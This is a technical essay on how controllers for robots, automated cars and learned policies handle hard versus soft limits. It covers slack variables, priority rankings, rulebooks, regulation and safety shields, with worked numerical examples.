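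For example, a delivery robot might be in a corridor with a wall 1 metre ahead and a person 2 metres behind, walking towards it at 1 metre per second. Avoiding the wall is a hard limit, and staying at least 2 metres from people is a soft one. With α = 0.5 per second, the wall condition allows a forward speed of at most 0.5 metres per second. The person is already 2 metres away, so the other condition requires a forward speed of at least 1 metre per second, and no speed satisfies both.

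The relaxed form adds slack to the soft condition only:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − s

The smallest slack s that works is 0.5 metres per second. The robot moves forward at 0.5 metres per second, and the gap to the person shrinks at the same rate. If the robot starts inside the soft limit, capping s at 0.5 would keep the exceedance below 0.5/α, or 1 metre. But the required slack keeps growing as the person walks on, so with a cap the program would soon have no solution. Once the conflict ends and s returns to zero, the condition forces the robot back towards the soft limit, at least halving the exceedance every 1.4 seconds.

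The barrier has to account for what the machine can physically do. A robot that cannot change speed instantly may have to start braking well before the simple distance condition requires it. The designer then has to include the stopping distance in h.

### Ranking limits instead of weighting them

With a strict priority order, the program relaxes a higher-ranked limit only if relaxing the lower-ranked ones is not enough. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the highest-ranked soft limit, holds it at that value, and then does the same for the next limit down. After the last soft limit, it chooses the remaining plan with the lowest objective value.

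Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop before an obstacle 18 metres ahead. It should stop at least 2 metres short of the obstacle and brake no harder than 3 metres per second squared, because a following car might hit it. The braking limit has priority over the gap. Keeping the full gap would require braking at 3.125 metres per second squared, so the controller cannot meet both limits. It keeps the braking limit in full and relaxes the gap. The car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops after 16.7 metres, 1.3 metres short of the obstacle.

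Weights can reproduce this order, but only in some situations. At 10 metres per second, braking slightly harder than 3 metres per second squared shortens the stop by 5.6 metres for each extra metre per second squared. A linear penalty therefore keeps the order if the weight on braking is more than 5.6 times the weight on the gap. At 20 metres per second, the ratio must exceed 22, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A ratio of 10 thus gives the intended order at 10 metres per second and the reverse at 20.

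Strict priority has its own drawbacks. It allows no trade-offs between ranks, so the program would give up the whole 2-metre gap to avoid exceeding the braking limit by 0.01 m/s². It also needs a separate optimisation for each rank. Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed a method of this kind, and Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) object in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* that it can take too much computation while the machine is running.

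### A pedestrian who moves unexpectedly

Quan and colleagues start from a predictive controller that guarantees safety under the strong assumption that nothing gets worse than predicted. Every plan must end with the car at a standstill, which they treat as safe. If the predictions hold, the rest of the old plan is still valid at the next step, so the controller always has at least one plan it can use. The guarantee fails if a pedestrian comes closer than the controller predicted.

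Their extension treats the limit on the car's position as hard and limits such as braking as adjustable. When a prediction fails, one calculation finds the smallest relaxation that still lets the car stop short of the pedestrian. Another then plans normally within the relaxed limits. The relaxation can take too long to calculate on the road, so they trained neural networks to estimate it. A second network predicts whether each permitted combination of relaxed limits is enough.

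They prove that the car never breaks the hard limit and exceeds the adjustable ones by no more than a set maximum. The proof requires bounds on how far the pedestrian can depart from the prediction and on the networks' error. It also requires a limit on how sharply a network's output can change with its input, so that a departure within the bound cannot relax the adjustable limits too far. If the pedestrian departs from the prediction by more than the bound, the published algorithm reports failure and stops.

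In the simulation, the controller replanned every 0.05 seconds and looked up to five seconds ahead. It could relax the limit on jerk (how abruptly the braking changes), either alone or together with the limit on braking. At 2.5 seconds, the pedestrian's position shifted by 1 metre. Relaxing the jerk limit alone was not enough, so the controller relaxed both. At about 3.6 seconds it went back to relaxing only the jerk limit, and the car stopped without a collision. The full optimisation also stopped the car, but the networks needed less computing time.

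Quan and colleagues ran the same scenario with ordinary slack penalties. Well-tuned weights, 10 on jerk and 1,500 on braking, did about as well as the strict order. With 100,000 on jerk and 10 on braking, the program mainly relaxed the braking limit instead. The advantage of a strict order is that it should still apply in situations for which nobody tuned the weights, but the simulation did not test that.

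The networks are the least certain part of the guarantee because Quan and colleagues assume the error bound without deriving it for the trained networks. They trained on speeds up to 5.5 metres per second and distances up to 5 metres, with samples 0.1 apart. If a network underestimates the relaxation needed, the program may find no plan, but it does not produce one that leads to a collision, because the position limit stays in place.

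### Relaxing a limit without an optimiser

*Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (Mehdifar, Bechlioulis and Dimarogonas, 2025) avoids the problem of having no plan by calculating the command from a formula, which needs no knowledge of the machine's mass, friction or disturbances. The formula combines all the hard limits into one number, which is positive when the machine is inside all of them, and does the same for the soft limits. One term always pushes the soft-limit number up. A second term pushes the hard-limit number up, but it switches on only near the edge of the region the hard limits allow and grows without bound as the machine approaches that edge.

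If the two pushes partly oppose each other near a hard limit, the controller enlarges the soft region by an amount r, which follows

dr/dt = c − kr

The conflict term c is positive only while the machine is near the hard limit and the pushes form an obtuse angle. When the conflict ends, c becomes zero and r decays at the rate k, which the designer chooses.

Mehdifar and colleagues prove that the machine always stays inside the hard limits and the enlarged soft region. They assume that it starts inside the hard limits, that the hard region never disappears or splits into separate pieces, and that the actuators can push in every direction. The soft region must also have no false peaks, where the push toward the region would vanish before the machine reached it. The method does not handle conflicts between soft goals and actuator limits. This is a large exclusion, because the hard term may require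 more force than a real motor can supply.

In one simulation, a ground robot had to stay within 1 metre of the point beneath a flying robot (the soft limit) without leaving its workspace (the hard limit). When the flying robot passed beyond the edge of the workspace, the ground robot stayed inside and exceeded the soft limit from about 6.5 to 11.5 seconds. In another run, with different starting settings and a later relaxation of the soft limit, the robot exceeded it only from about 7 to 10.5 seconds but went closer to the edge of the workspace. The formula controls a point 20 centimetres in front of the robot's centre, so a designer would have to use a smaller workspace in the formula to leave room for the rest of the robot's body.

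The method can also deadlock. In a third example, a round obstacle stood exactly between the robot and a stationary target. The soft term pushed the robot towards the target and the hard term pushed it back, until the two cancelled and the robot stopped beside the obstacle. The robot could have met both sets of limits by driving around the obstacle. The conflict term stayed on, so r settled above zero and the soft region remained enlarged.

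Only starting points on the line through the obstacle and the target led to this deadlock, and moving the target back and forth by 1 centimetre freed the robot. Mehdifar and colleagues conclude that such deadlocks are unstable in practice, though they cannot rule them out in general. A U-shaped wall might well trap the robot from many more starting points, because the formula uses only the local slope and includes no search for a way around. Stopping is harmless for a ground robot but would not be for an aeroplane.

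If the conflict ends for good, the soft limits hold again within a finite time. The controller always keeps some margin m inside the enlarged soft region, so the machine is back inside the true limits once r has shrunk below m. Starting from r₀, this takes at most

ln(r₀/m)/k

seconds after the conflict ends, provided that the initial period for meeting the soft limits has also passed. With r₀ = 3, m = 0.1 and the simulations' k of 1.5 per second, that is about 2.3 seconds. Doubling k would halve the time for the same r₀ and m. The length of the conflict does not affect the bound.

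However, a designer cannot calculate this time beforehand, because m depends on the unknown dynamics. The same is true of the largest value r can reach. Mehdifar and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee that an exceedance will stay below a chosen ceiling or end within a chosen time, such as 30 seconds. Quan and colleagues set a ceiling, but their controller can fail to find a plan.

### Where relaxation goes wrong

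All of these methods depend on the designer sorting the limits correctly. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) describes replacing limits on the state with quadratic penalties as common practice, and applies such penalties to obstacles. As the example with x ≤ 10 shows, a quadratic penalty lets the planned path enter the forbidden area slightly whenever that lowers the objective, even if a clear path exists. The designer can model the obstacle as larger than it is, but the necessary margin depends on how much cutting the corner lowers the objective, which changes with the situation.

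Weighting violations can also make a controller commit one grave violation to avoid many small ones. Suppose a car can either come half a metre too close to a cyclist for 0.25 seconds or cross a lane line by 0.1 metres for three seconds. With steps of 0.05 seconds and equal linear weights, the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for the cyclist option and 60 × 0.1 = 6 for the lane option, so the controller passes too close to the cyclist. Tripling the weight on the cyclist violation raises its penalty to 7.5 and reverses the choice. But if the car would have to stay over the line for four seconds, the lane penalty rises to 8, and the controller again passes too close to the cyclist. A strict ranking avoids this, which is one reason to rank traffic rules instead of weighting them.

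Several limits can share a single slack variable. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the penalty then depends only on the largest violation at each step. When one large violation is unavoidable, the controller can violate the other limits by up to the same scaled amount without increasing the penalty. Separate slack variables prevent this, but each one needs its own weight.

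Sometimes no command can satisfy a hard limit. At 5.5 metres per second, the top speed in Quan and colleagues' training data, a car can stop within 1 metre only by braking at about 15 metres per second squared. Tyres on a dry road allow perhaps 9. If a pedestrian steps out 1 metre ahead, relaxing every comfort limit will not prevent a collision, and a program that strictly enforces the hard limit will return no command. Yet braking at 9 would cut the impact speed to 3.5 metres per second and remove 60% of the car's kinetic energy.

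The controller therefore also needs a command for when no plan can avoid breaking a hard limit. One solution is to add slack to the hard limit as well, ranked so that the program uses it only in this case. The car would then brake as hard as it can. The slack does not make the violation permissible, so the record should still show that the car broke a hard limit. Reachability calculations can identify in advance the states from which a violation is unavoidable, so that the car approaches the crossing slowly enough to stay out of them.

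## Automated cars: when a traffic rule may be broken

An object can still fall into the path of a car that slows down for crossings. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road when a heavy crate drops off a trailer and lands 20 metres ahead. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which may or may not be clear. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to the most its tyres allow, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it would hit the crate at about 9 metres per second. It could instead avoid the crate by moving 2 metres sideways within one second, which takes a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The tyres can provide that, but the car would cross the solid line.

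| Limit | Kind | Can it yield here? |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre grip, about 8 m/s² | Physical | No |
| Avoiding collisions | Safety | Only if every available path ends in a collision |
| Solid line | Legal | Perhaps, if the oncoming lane is clear |
| Passenger comfort | Preference | Yes |

Crossing the same line is a different question when a delivery van is parked in the lane and the car detects it from 200 metres away. The car can stop gently without endangering anyone, but it may then wait behind the van for an hour.

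### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, which includes the movements of everyone in the scene. A score of zero means the car complied, and higher scores mean worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete.

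The way violations are scored determines what the car does once it has to break a rule. If compliance with a 45 km/h speed limit scores 0 and any violation scores 1, a car that must exceed the limit gains nothing by exceeding it only slightly. Censi and colleagues instead suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. They suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. They don't classify any outcome as forbidden, because a car that faces only bad outcomes still has to choose one.

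Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Crossing the line into a clear oncoming lane violates the lane rule more than braking does, but it violates the collision rule less. The car crosses the line because the collision rule ranks higher.

If another car is coming, the automated car will hit either the obstacle in its lane or the oncoming car. Censi and colleagues propose splitting the collision rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that a third party causes. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

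Researchers tested how ranking collisions by fault affected the planner of a converted Renault Zoe. They presented the planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the Zoe at 1 metre per second. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared. When both kinds of collision counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

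The collision was unavoidable only because braking was limited to 3.5 metres per second squared. At that rate the Zoe needs 12.9 metres to stop, but at 8 metres per second squared it needs only 5.6. The experiment treated the limit as hard, although it is well below what the tyres' grip allows, and gave it priority over avoiding either of two kinds of collision. Before deciding which rules a car should break first, a designer has to check that none of the limits treated as physical is actually a preference.

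### Rules without a ranking

Censi and colleagues consider a version of the parked-van scene with four possible paths. The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. The rules for lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle fall between these two and are not ranked relative to each other.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
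| a: stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

Path a is the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable because each is better on a rule that the other breaks, and no higher rule separates them. Whoever builds the planner can choose which of the two rules ranks higher. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. The opposite ranking gives c, d, b, a. In tests with a stationary vehicle, the planner using the first ranking stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle, while the planner using the second crossed the lane boundary.

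Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage. They want national or global regulations to settle the rules on safety and liability after public debate, while manufacturers choose the rest. Manufacturers can then refine a shared rulebook without reversing its existing preferences, as long as they add new rules only at the bottom of the ranking. But two cars with the same official rulebook may pass the same van differently, and an oncoming driver can't see which ranking a car uses.

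Giving two rules equal rank is different from leaving them unranked. A designer can merge two equally ranked rules into one by adding their weighted scores, but this brings back the problem of choosing penalty weights. In another test, changing one of these weights changed where the car moved into the correct lane before a junction.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Apart from human safety at the top, they regarded the order of the groups as open to debate.

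### Finding the smallest violation

A rulebook ranks outcomes but does not steer the car. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combines ranked rules with control barrier functions. It removes the incomparable cases by requiring that, for any two rules, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. To compare two paths, the program finds the highest-ranked rule that each one breaks. The path for which that rule ranks lower is better. If the ranks are equal, the path with the smaller maximum score at that rank is better, and if those scores are also equal, the program moves down to the next rank.

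If no path obeys every rule, the controller relaxes groups of rules in strict priority order, starting with the lowest and trying combinations of groups as it moves up. Limits on acceleration, braking and steering always stay hard. With n groups there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, but the controller needed only two or three attempts in the simulated cases.

In the first scenario, the car has to pass a parked vehicle and a pedestrian while another car drives alongside. The required clearance grows with speed, so relaxing the minimum speed limit let the car slow down and pass closer without breaking the clearance rules. Its violation of the minimum speed limit scored 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1.

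The third scenario resembles the parked van. The controller again relaxed the minimum speed first, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking, because lane keeping ranked above the minimum speed and standing still broke only the minimum speed rule. Xiao and colleagues called the outcome undesirable and relaxed lane keeping by hand. The car then passed the vehicle, with scores of 0.058 for leaving the lane and 0.359 for driving too slowly.

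They suggest adding a rule about reaching the destination and ranking it above lane keeping. This would let the car pass the stationary van, but it could also make the car cross a solid line to overtake a queue at a traffic light. The planner would have to predict that the van will stay where it is and the queue will move, which ranking the rules cannot do.

These results come from a version of the controller that was given every road user's movements in advance. A second version used only what sensors could detect within 20 metres, and its score for driving too slowly rose from 0.359 to 0.603. It also needed about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer. At 20 metres per second a car covers 18 metres in that time, so the car would have almost reached the crate before the controller computed its first command.

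### An oncoming lane that may be clear

Both methods compare outcomes as if the planner knew what would happen, but in the crate scene, the car may be unable to tell whether the oncoming lane is empty. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies the idea to control.

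A rough calculation shows that whether the car should cross the line depends heavily on how the collision rule scores a crash. Hitting the crate at 9 metres per second releases about 40 joules per kilogram of car. A head-on collision between two equally heavy cars, each travelling at 20 metres per second, releases 400 joules per kilogram of one car. If the rule scores expected energy, the car should cross when the chance of meeting another car is below 10%. If the rule scores only whether a collision happens, the car should cross at any chance below 100%, which would be reckless. Even the energy score does not distinguish between risk to the car's own passengers and risk to people in another car.

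The planner also causes some emergencies itself. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a sign that restricts overtaking. A planner with a horizon of only a few seconds predicts no violation when the car pulls out. By the time the sign comes within that horizon, the car may have no room to finish overtaking or drop back, and has to break a rule. If the permission covers any unavoidable violation, it will regularly excuse violations that this planner caused by planning badly.

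Rankings may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, groups rules so that designers can give the groups different priorities in different scenarios. This may describe good driving better than one fixed order, but it makes the rules the car may break depend partly on how software classifies the scene.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds ranked rules to predictive control with tiered slack variables. Its catalogue has 25 rules, far fewer than the 200 that Censi and colleagues expected. One rule limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, which the swerve around the crate would exceed. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that never register a violation.

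### Evasive action in regulation and in theory

UN Regulation No. 157, the older UN rule on automated driving, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Its original version, in force since January 2021, requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The system may brake as hard as the car can and may swerve, but the front tyre must not cross the lane marking. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only about 0.85 metres on each side, so it could not make the 2-metre swerve and would have to brake and hit the crate. This limit makes more sense on the roads the regulation covers, which have a physical barrier against oncoming traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, so the danger in leaving the lane comes mostly from faster traffic alongside or behind.

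Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, has a broader provision that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. In the crate scene, this would require the car to cross the line if the oncoming lane is clear and to stay in its lane if it is not. Censi and colleagues claim that their two collision rules fully capture the model. Their rulebook produces the same choice here, but it also ranks the remaining bad outcomes, whereas the provision does not cover cases where every path causes an accident.

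The model also defines a safe following distance. Behind a stationary object, it is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a the most it might accelerate before reacting, and b its braking. At 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 8 metres per second squared, d is about 38 metres. The crate landed at 20, so the car had no chance to keep this distance. If the crate had been visible in the road from 60 metres away, the car could have stopped, and a collision would have been its own fault. A regulator could use the same test as a trigger, permitting the car to cross the line only if it had kept a safe distance until the obstacle appeared.

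The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a framework for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, parties to the 1958 treaty have six months to object to the first text, UN Regulation No. 185, which takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The second, a global technical regulation, covers countries such as the United States. Each country decides how much of such a regulation to adopt and must explain in writing if it cannot adopt it, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

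Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists a duty to avoid collisions and a duty to comply with traffic laws. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, adds a duty to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow. In the crate scene, complying with traffic laws conflicts with avoiding a collision, and behind the parked van it conflicts with avoiding disruption to traffic. Under the general standard, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would probably cross the line to avoid the crate and, after looking carefully, to pass the van.

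Manufacturers must show that they meet this standard in a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without measurable criteria, and warns that safety cases could become unreviewed self-attestations. Countries are still working on a guide to interpreting the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the guide for possible adoption in March 2027.

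GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises a Chinese proposal for more detailed tests, in which automated cars would follow the same traffic rules as human drivers and be assessed on 398 criteria. Detailed criteria make ordinary compliance easier to check, but a test that penalises every line crossing would also fail a car that crossed a line to avoid a crate.

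### Breaking rules without an emergency

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars passing a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

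In the same month that it began the Waymo investigation, NHTSA opened another into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and crossing double yellow lines into the opposing lane while going straight. Many of the reports were owners' complaints, so they are allegations rather than findings.

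Both investigations show that automated cars can break important rules when nothing threatens them. Neither concerns a car that deliberately used an emergency exception, so they cannot show how often cars would misuse one. The Atlanta car's behaviour looks much like the correct way to pass a parked van, so allowing cars to drive around stationary vehicles would depend on their reliably telling a van from a school bus with its lights flashing.

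### How narrow the exception should be

The crate is the clearest case for a narrow exception. If the oncoming lane is clear, a strict ban on crossing the line causes a collision at 9 metres per second without preventing any other harm. A ban can also cause harm when the automated car waits behind the parked van, because drivers stuck behind it may pull out around both vehicles, with a worse view and further to travel in the oncoming lane. Britain's Highway Code already lets human drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

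Opponents can reply that a solid line often marks a place where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake. If the car passes the van at 5 metres per second and spends 30 metres in the oncoming lane, the pass takes six seconds. An oncoming car at 20 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time, so the automated car needs about 150 metres of clear view before it pulls out. Where it cannot see that far, the line is there because the manoeuvre is dangerous, and a planner that treats the line as a low-ranked preference discards that information. Other drivers also rely on the line, and an oncoming driver who sees a car swerve across it may swerve to the same side.

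The risk from each exception also depends on how often cars use it. Suppose a fleet crosses solid lines 1,000 times a year to avoid sudden obstacles and a million times to pass parked vans, and wrongly judges the oncoming lane to be clear once in 10,000 crossings. The emergency exception would cause one dangerous crossing every ten years, and the parked-van exception 100 a year. Even if hurried judgements in emergencies were 100 times as error-prone, they would cause only ten a year. The two exceptions therefore need separate conditions. A car behind a parked van has time to wait, measure its view of the road or ask a remote operator for help, so a regulator can demand much stronger evidence that the lane is clear.

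Xiao and colleagues offer a way to check afterwards whether a car needed to break a rule. Their program searches for a path that violates the ranked rules less than the one the car drove. If it finds one, the car fails. In the first scenario, a hand-drawn path that broke the minimum speed rule with a score of 0.682 failed because the program found one that scored 0.539. The test is harsh when the alternative is only slightly better, so they suggest a "provisional pass" for close cases. The test also uses full knowledge of everyone's movements, so to judge the decision fairly, an investigator would have to rerun it with only what the car's sensors had recorded.

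Regulators would also need to know when cars use an exception. Consumer Reports wants crash and incident reports to state at least whether the system was outside its intended conditions, had failed, or had requested help or begun a fallback stop, and whether anyone had assisted remotely. The list omits whether the car broke a traffic rule deliberately. Without that entry, a regulator could not tell a deliberate line crossing from a failure to detect the line, and crossings that ended without an incident would go uncounted.

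## Learned controllers: how training treats hard and soft limits

A planner that uses a rulebook compares possible paths while the car is driving, but a trained network's trade-offs are fixed during training. The designer must therefore either build the limits into the training or enforce them outside the network.

Reinforcement learning uses reward-guided trial and error to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next command, called an action, from the current state. A policy can be partly random. For example, in the same state it might brake 99 times in 100 and accelerate once.

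### Limits on an average

The standard way to add a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) In the form given by *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

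where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost, and the designer chooses the threshold d. The cost might be 1 for every second outside a limit. Programs usually solve the problem by putting a price λ on cost:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]

If the average cost is above d, training raises the price. If it is below d, training lowers the price.

The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected value, which is an average over flights. Suppose one policy spends one second outside a limit on every flight, and another spends 100 seconds outside it on one flight in 100 and none on the rest. Both average one second per flight, so both satisfy d = 1. If the overloaded part fails after 30 seconds, the second policy destroys it on one flight in 100. Calling the limit hard does not change this. If each collision counts as 1 and d is 0.01, a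 policy that crashes on one flight in 100 still meets the constraint. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of constraint "a soft statistical statement".

Setting d to zero would help in theory, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if there are no violations. But training can only estimate the average from a limited number of simulated flights. After 1,000 flights without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The penalty weight can also never fall when d is zero, since every violation raises it and no flight can have a negative cost, so the policy may become too cautious to be useful.

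Many versions also discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps into the flight counts for less than 1% of the same violation at the start. A stall just before touchdown is no less serious than one earlier in the flight, so a discount that suits the reward may be wrong for the cost.

The designer can apply the threshold to each step instead of the whole run. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) presents this per-step constraint as a way to avoid accidents and damage, but it still limits only an expected value. With a threshold of 0.01, a policy that accelerates towards an obstacle once in 100 times would satisfy the constraint.

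### Limits on every run

A stricter formulation, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, requires that

P(total cost ≤ ξ) = 1

where ξ is the budget for a single run. The policy that spends 100 seconds outside the limit on one flight in 100 now fails, unless the budget is at least 100 seconds.

To meet such a constraint, *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, much as Mballo and colleagues do in their landing calculation. Each simulated run can start with a different random budget, so that one network learns to work with all of them. But a trained network only approximates good behaviour in the conditions its simulator produces, so meeting the constraint with probability one in simulation does not guarantee meeting it in a gust the simulator never generates. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

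### Removing actions before the policy chooses

A shield enforces a limit at each step, regardless of the reward. It uses a model of the machine to find the actions that would be unsafe in the current state and lets the policy choose only from the rest. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. Agents with shields earned a high reward early in training and committed few violations. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but committed violations throughout training.

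Another type of shield lets the policy choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields of this type intervene only when the policy is about to act unsafely, which can force it into a safe but inefficient action. Both types depend on a model of the system. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a shielded agent can still break its limits if that model does not match the system's structure.

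Tomashevskiy uses a shield to turn a budget for the whole run into a limit on each action. Leaving aside a tiny correction that avoids division by zero, the most an action may cost is

remaining budget / remaining steps

multiplied by a factor that shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the first 50 steps cost nothing, it rises to 0.2. In four simulated driving tasks, adding the shield to a trained network cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Some collisions remained because the cost measures closeness to other vehicles, not collisions. The guarantee also assumes that the cost estimate is accurate and that every state offers an acceptable alternative. The comparison was with the same network unshielded, so it does not reveal how much better the changing limit is than a fixed one.

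This rule suits a steady series of small costs better than an emergency. Even in light traffic, an evasive manoeuvre with a cost of 1 becomes available only after 90 steps without any cost, even if the car needs it at step 10. Under the formula, the basic limit cannot fall while every action obeys it, because each action then uses no more than its equal share of what is left. Only traffic or an action that breaks the limit can tighten it, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening when costs build up.

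### A hypersonic aircraft that may leave its box

A shield can also separate hard limits from soft ones by removing only the actions that threaten a hard limit. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated 12-tonne aircraft cruising at an altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 metres per second, about eight times the speed of sound. The controller chooses among 20 actions, each pairing one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings.

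| Quantity | Kind of limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Soft | 27 to 43 km |
| Speed | Soft | 1,700 to 3,300 m/s |
| Path angle | Soft | Within 5° of level |
| Mach number | Hard | 4 to 15 |
| Dynamic pressure, load factor, heating rate | Hard | Upper limits, with no values published |

The upper and lower bounds on altitude, speed and path angle make six soft constraints, which together form a "safety box". The aircraft may leave the box without ending the simulated episode, but exceeding a hard limit counts as physical failure and ends the episode at once. The hard lower limit on speed is Mach 4, below which the engine in the model produces no thrust. At an altitude of 35 kilometres, Mach 4 is about 1,230 metres per second, roughly 470 metres per second below the soft limit.

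Before training, a program finds the viable states, where the aircraft can stay within every hard limit from then on. It divides the possible states into about 10,000 cells and simulates every action for one time step from a single point representing each cell. It deletes a cell if no action from it both obeys the hard limits and leads to a cell that hasn't been deleted, and repeats this until there are no more cells to delete. Suppose every action from cell B breaks a hard limit, and the only action from cell A that obeys the limits leads to B. The first pass deletes B and the second deletes A, even though the action from A to B breaks no hard limit.

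In each remaining cell, the policy may choose only actions that obey the hard limits and lead to another remaining cell. The same restriction applies when the program estimates future rewards, so a state's estimated value never includes rewards from actions that the shield would forbid.

The reward encourages the policy to return the aircraft to the box. At the upper edge of the altitude range, with everything else nominal, the policy loses about 2.6 points per step, plus small penalties for control effort. Just outside, it loses about 75. It loses another 10 whenever it moves further from the centre, and earns points for moving closer. The large drop at the edge gives the policy little reason to linger outside, but no time limit or cap on total violations prevents it from doing so.

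The published result is one simulated flight. The aircraft started with its path angle outside the box, returned, and stayed inside for the rest of the run without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar reports no comparison with another controller and no success rate over many starting states, and leaves uncertainty and robustness to future work. The reward must have kept the aircraft in the box, not the restricted set of actions as the paper claims, because those restrictions protect only the hard limits.

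The viability calculation may also be too coarse to detect some unsafe states. If its 10,000 cells divide altitude, speed, path angle and mass evenly, each variable gets ten divisions, so a cell is at least 1.6 kilometres high. Even climbing at 5°, the aircraft needs more than three seconds to get from the middle of such a cell to its top. With a much shorter time step, it could appear to stay in the same cell, and the program would count the cell as viable even if the aircraft were heading for a hard limit. The paper does not state the time step. It also describes the deletion rule inconsistently: in the definition, a state is kept if the aircraft can remain safe from it, but in the simulation section, a state is kept if the aircraft can reach a goal from it. A state from which the aircraft can fly safely forever but cannot reach the goal would be kept only under the definition.

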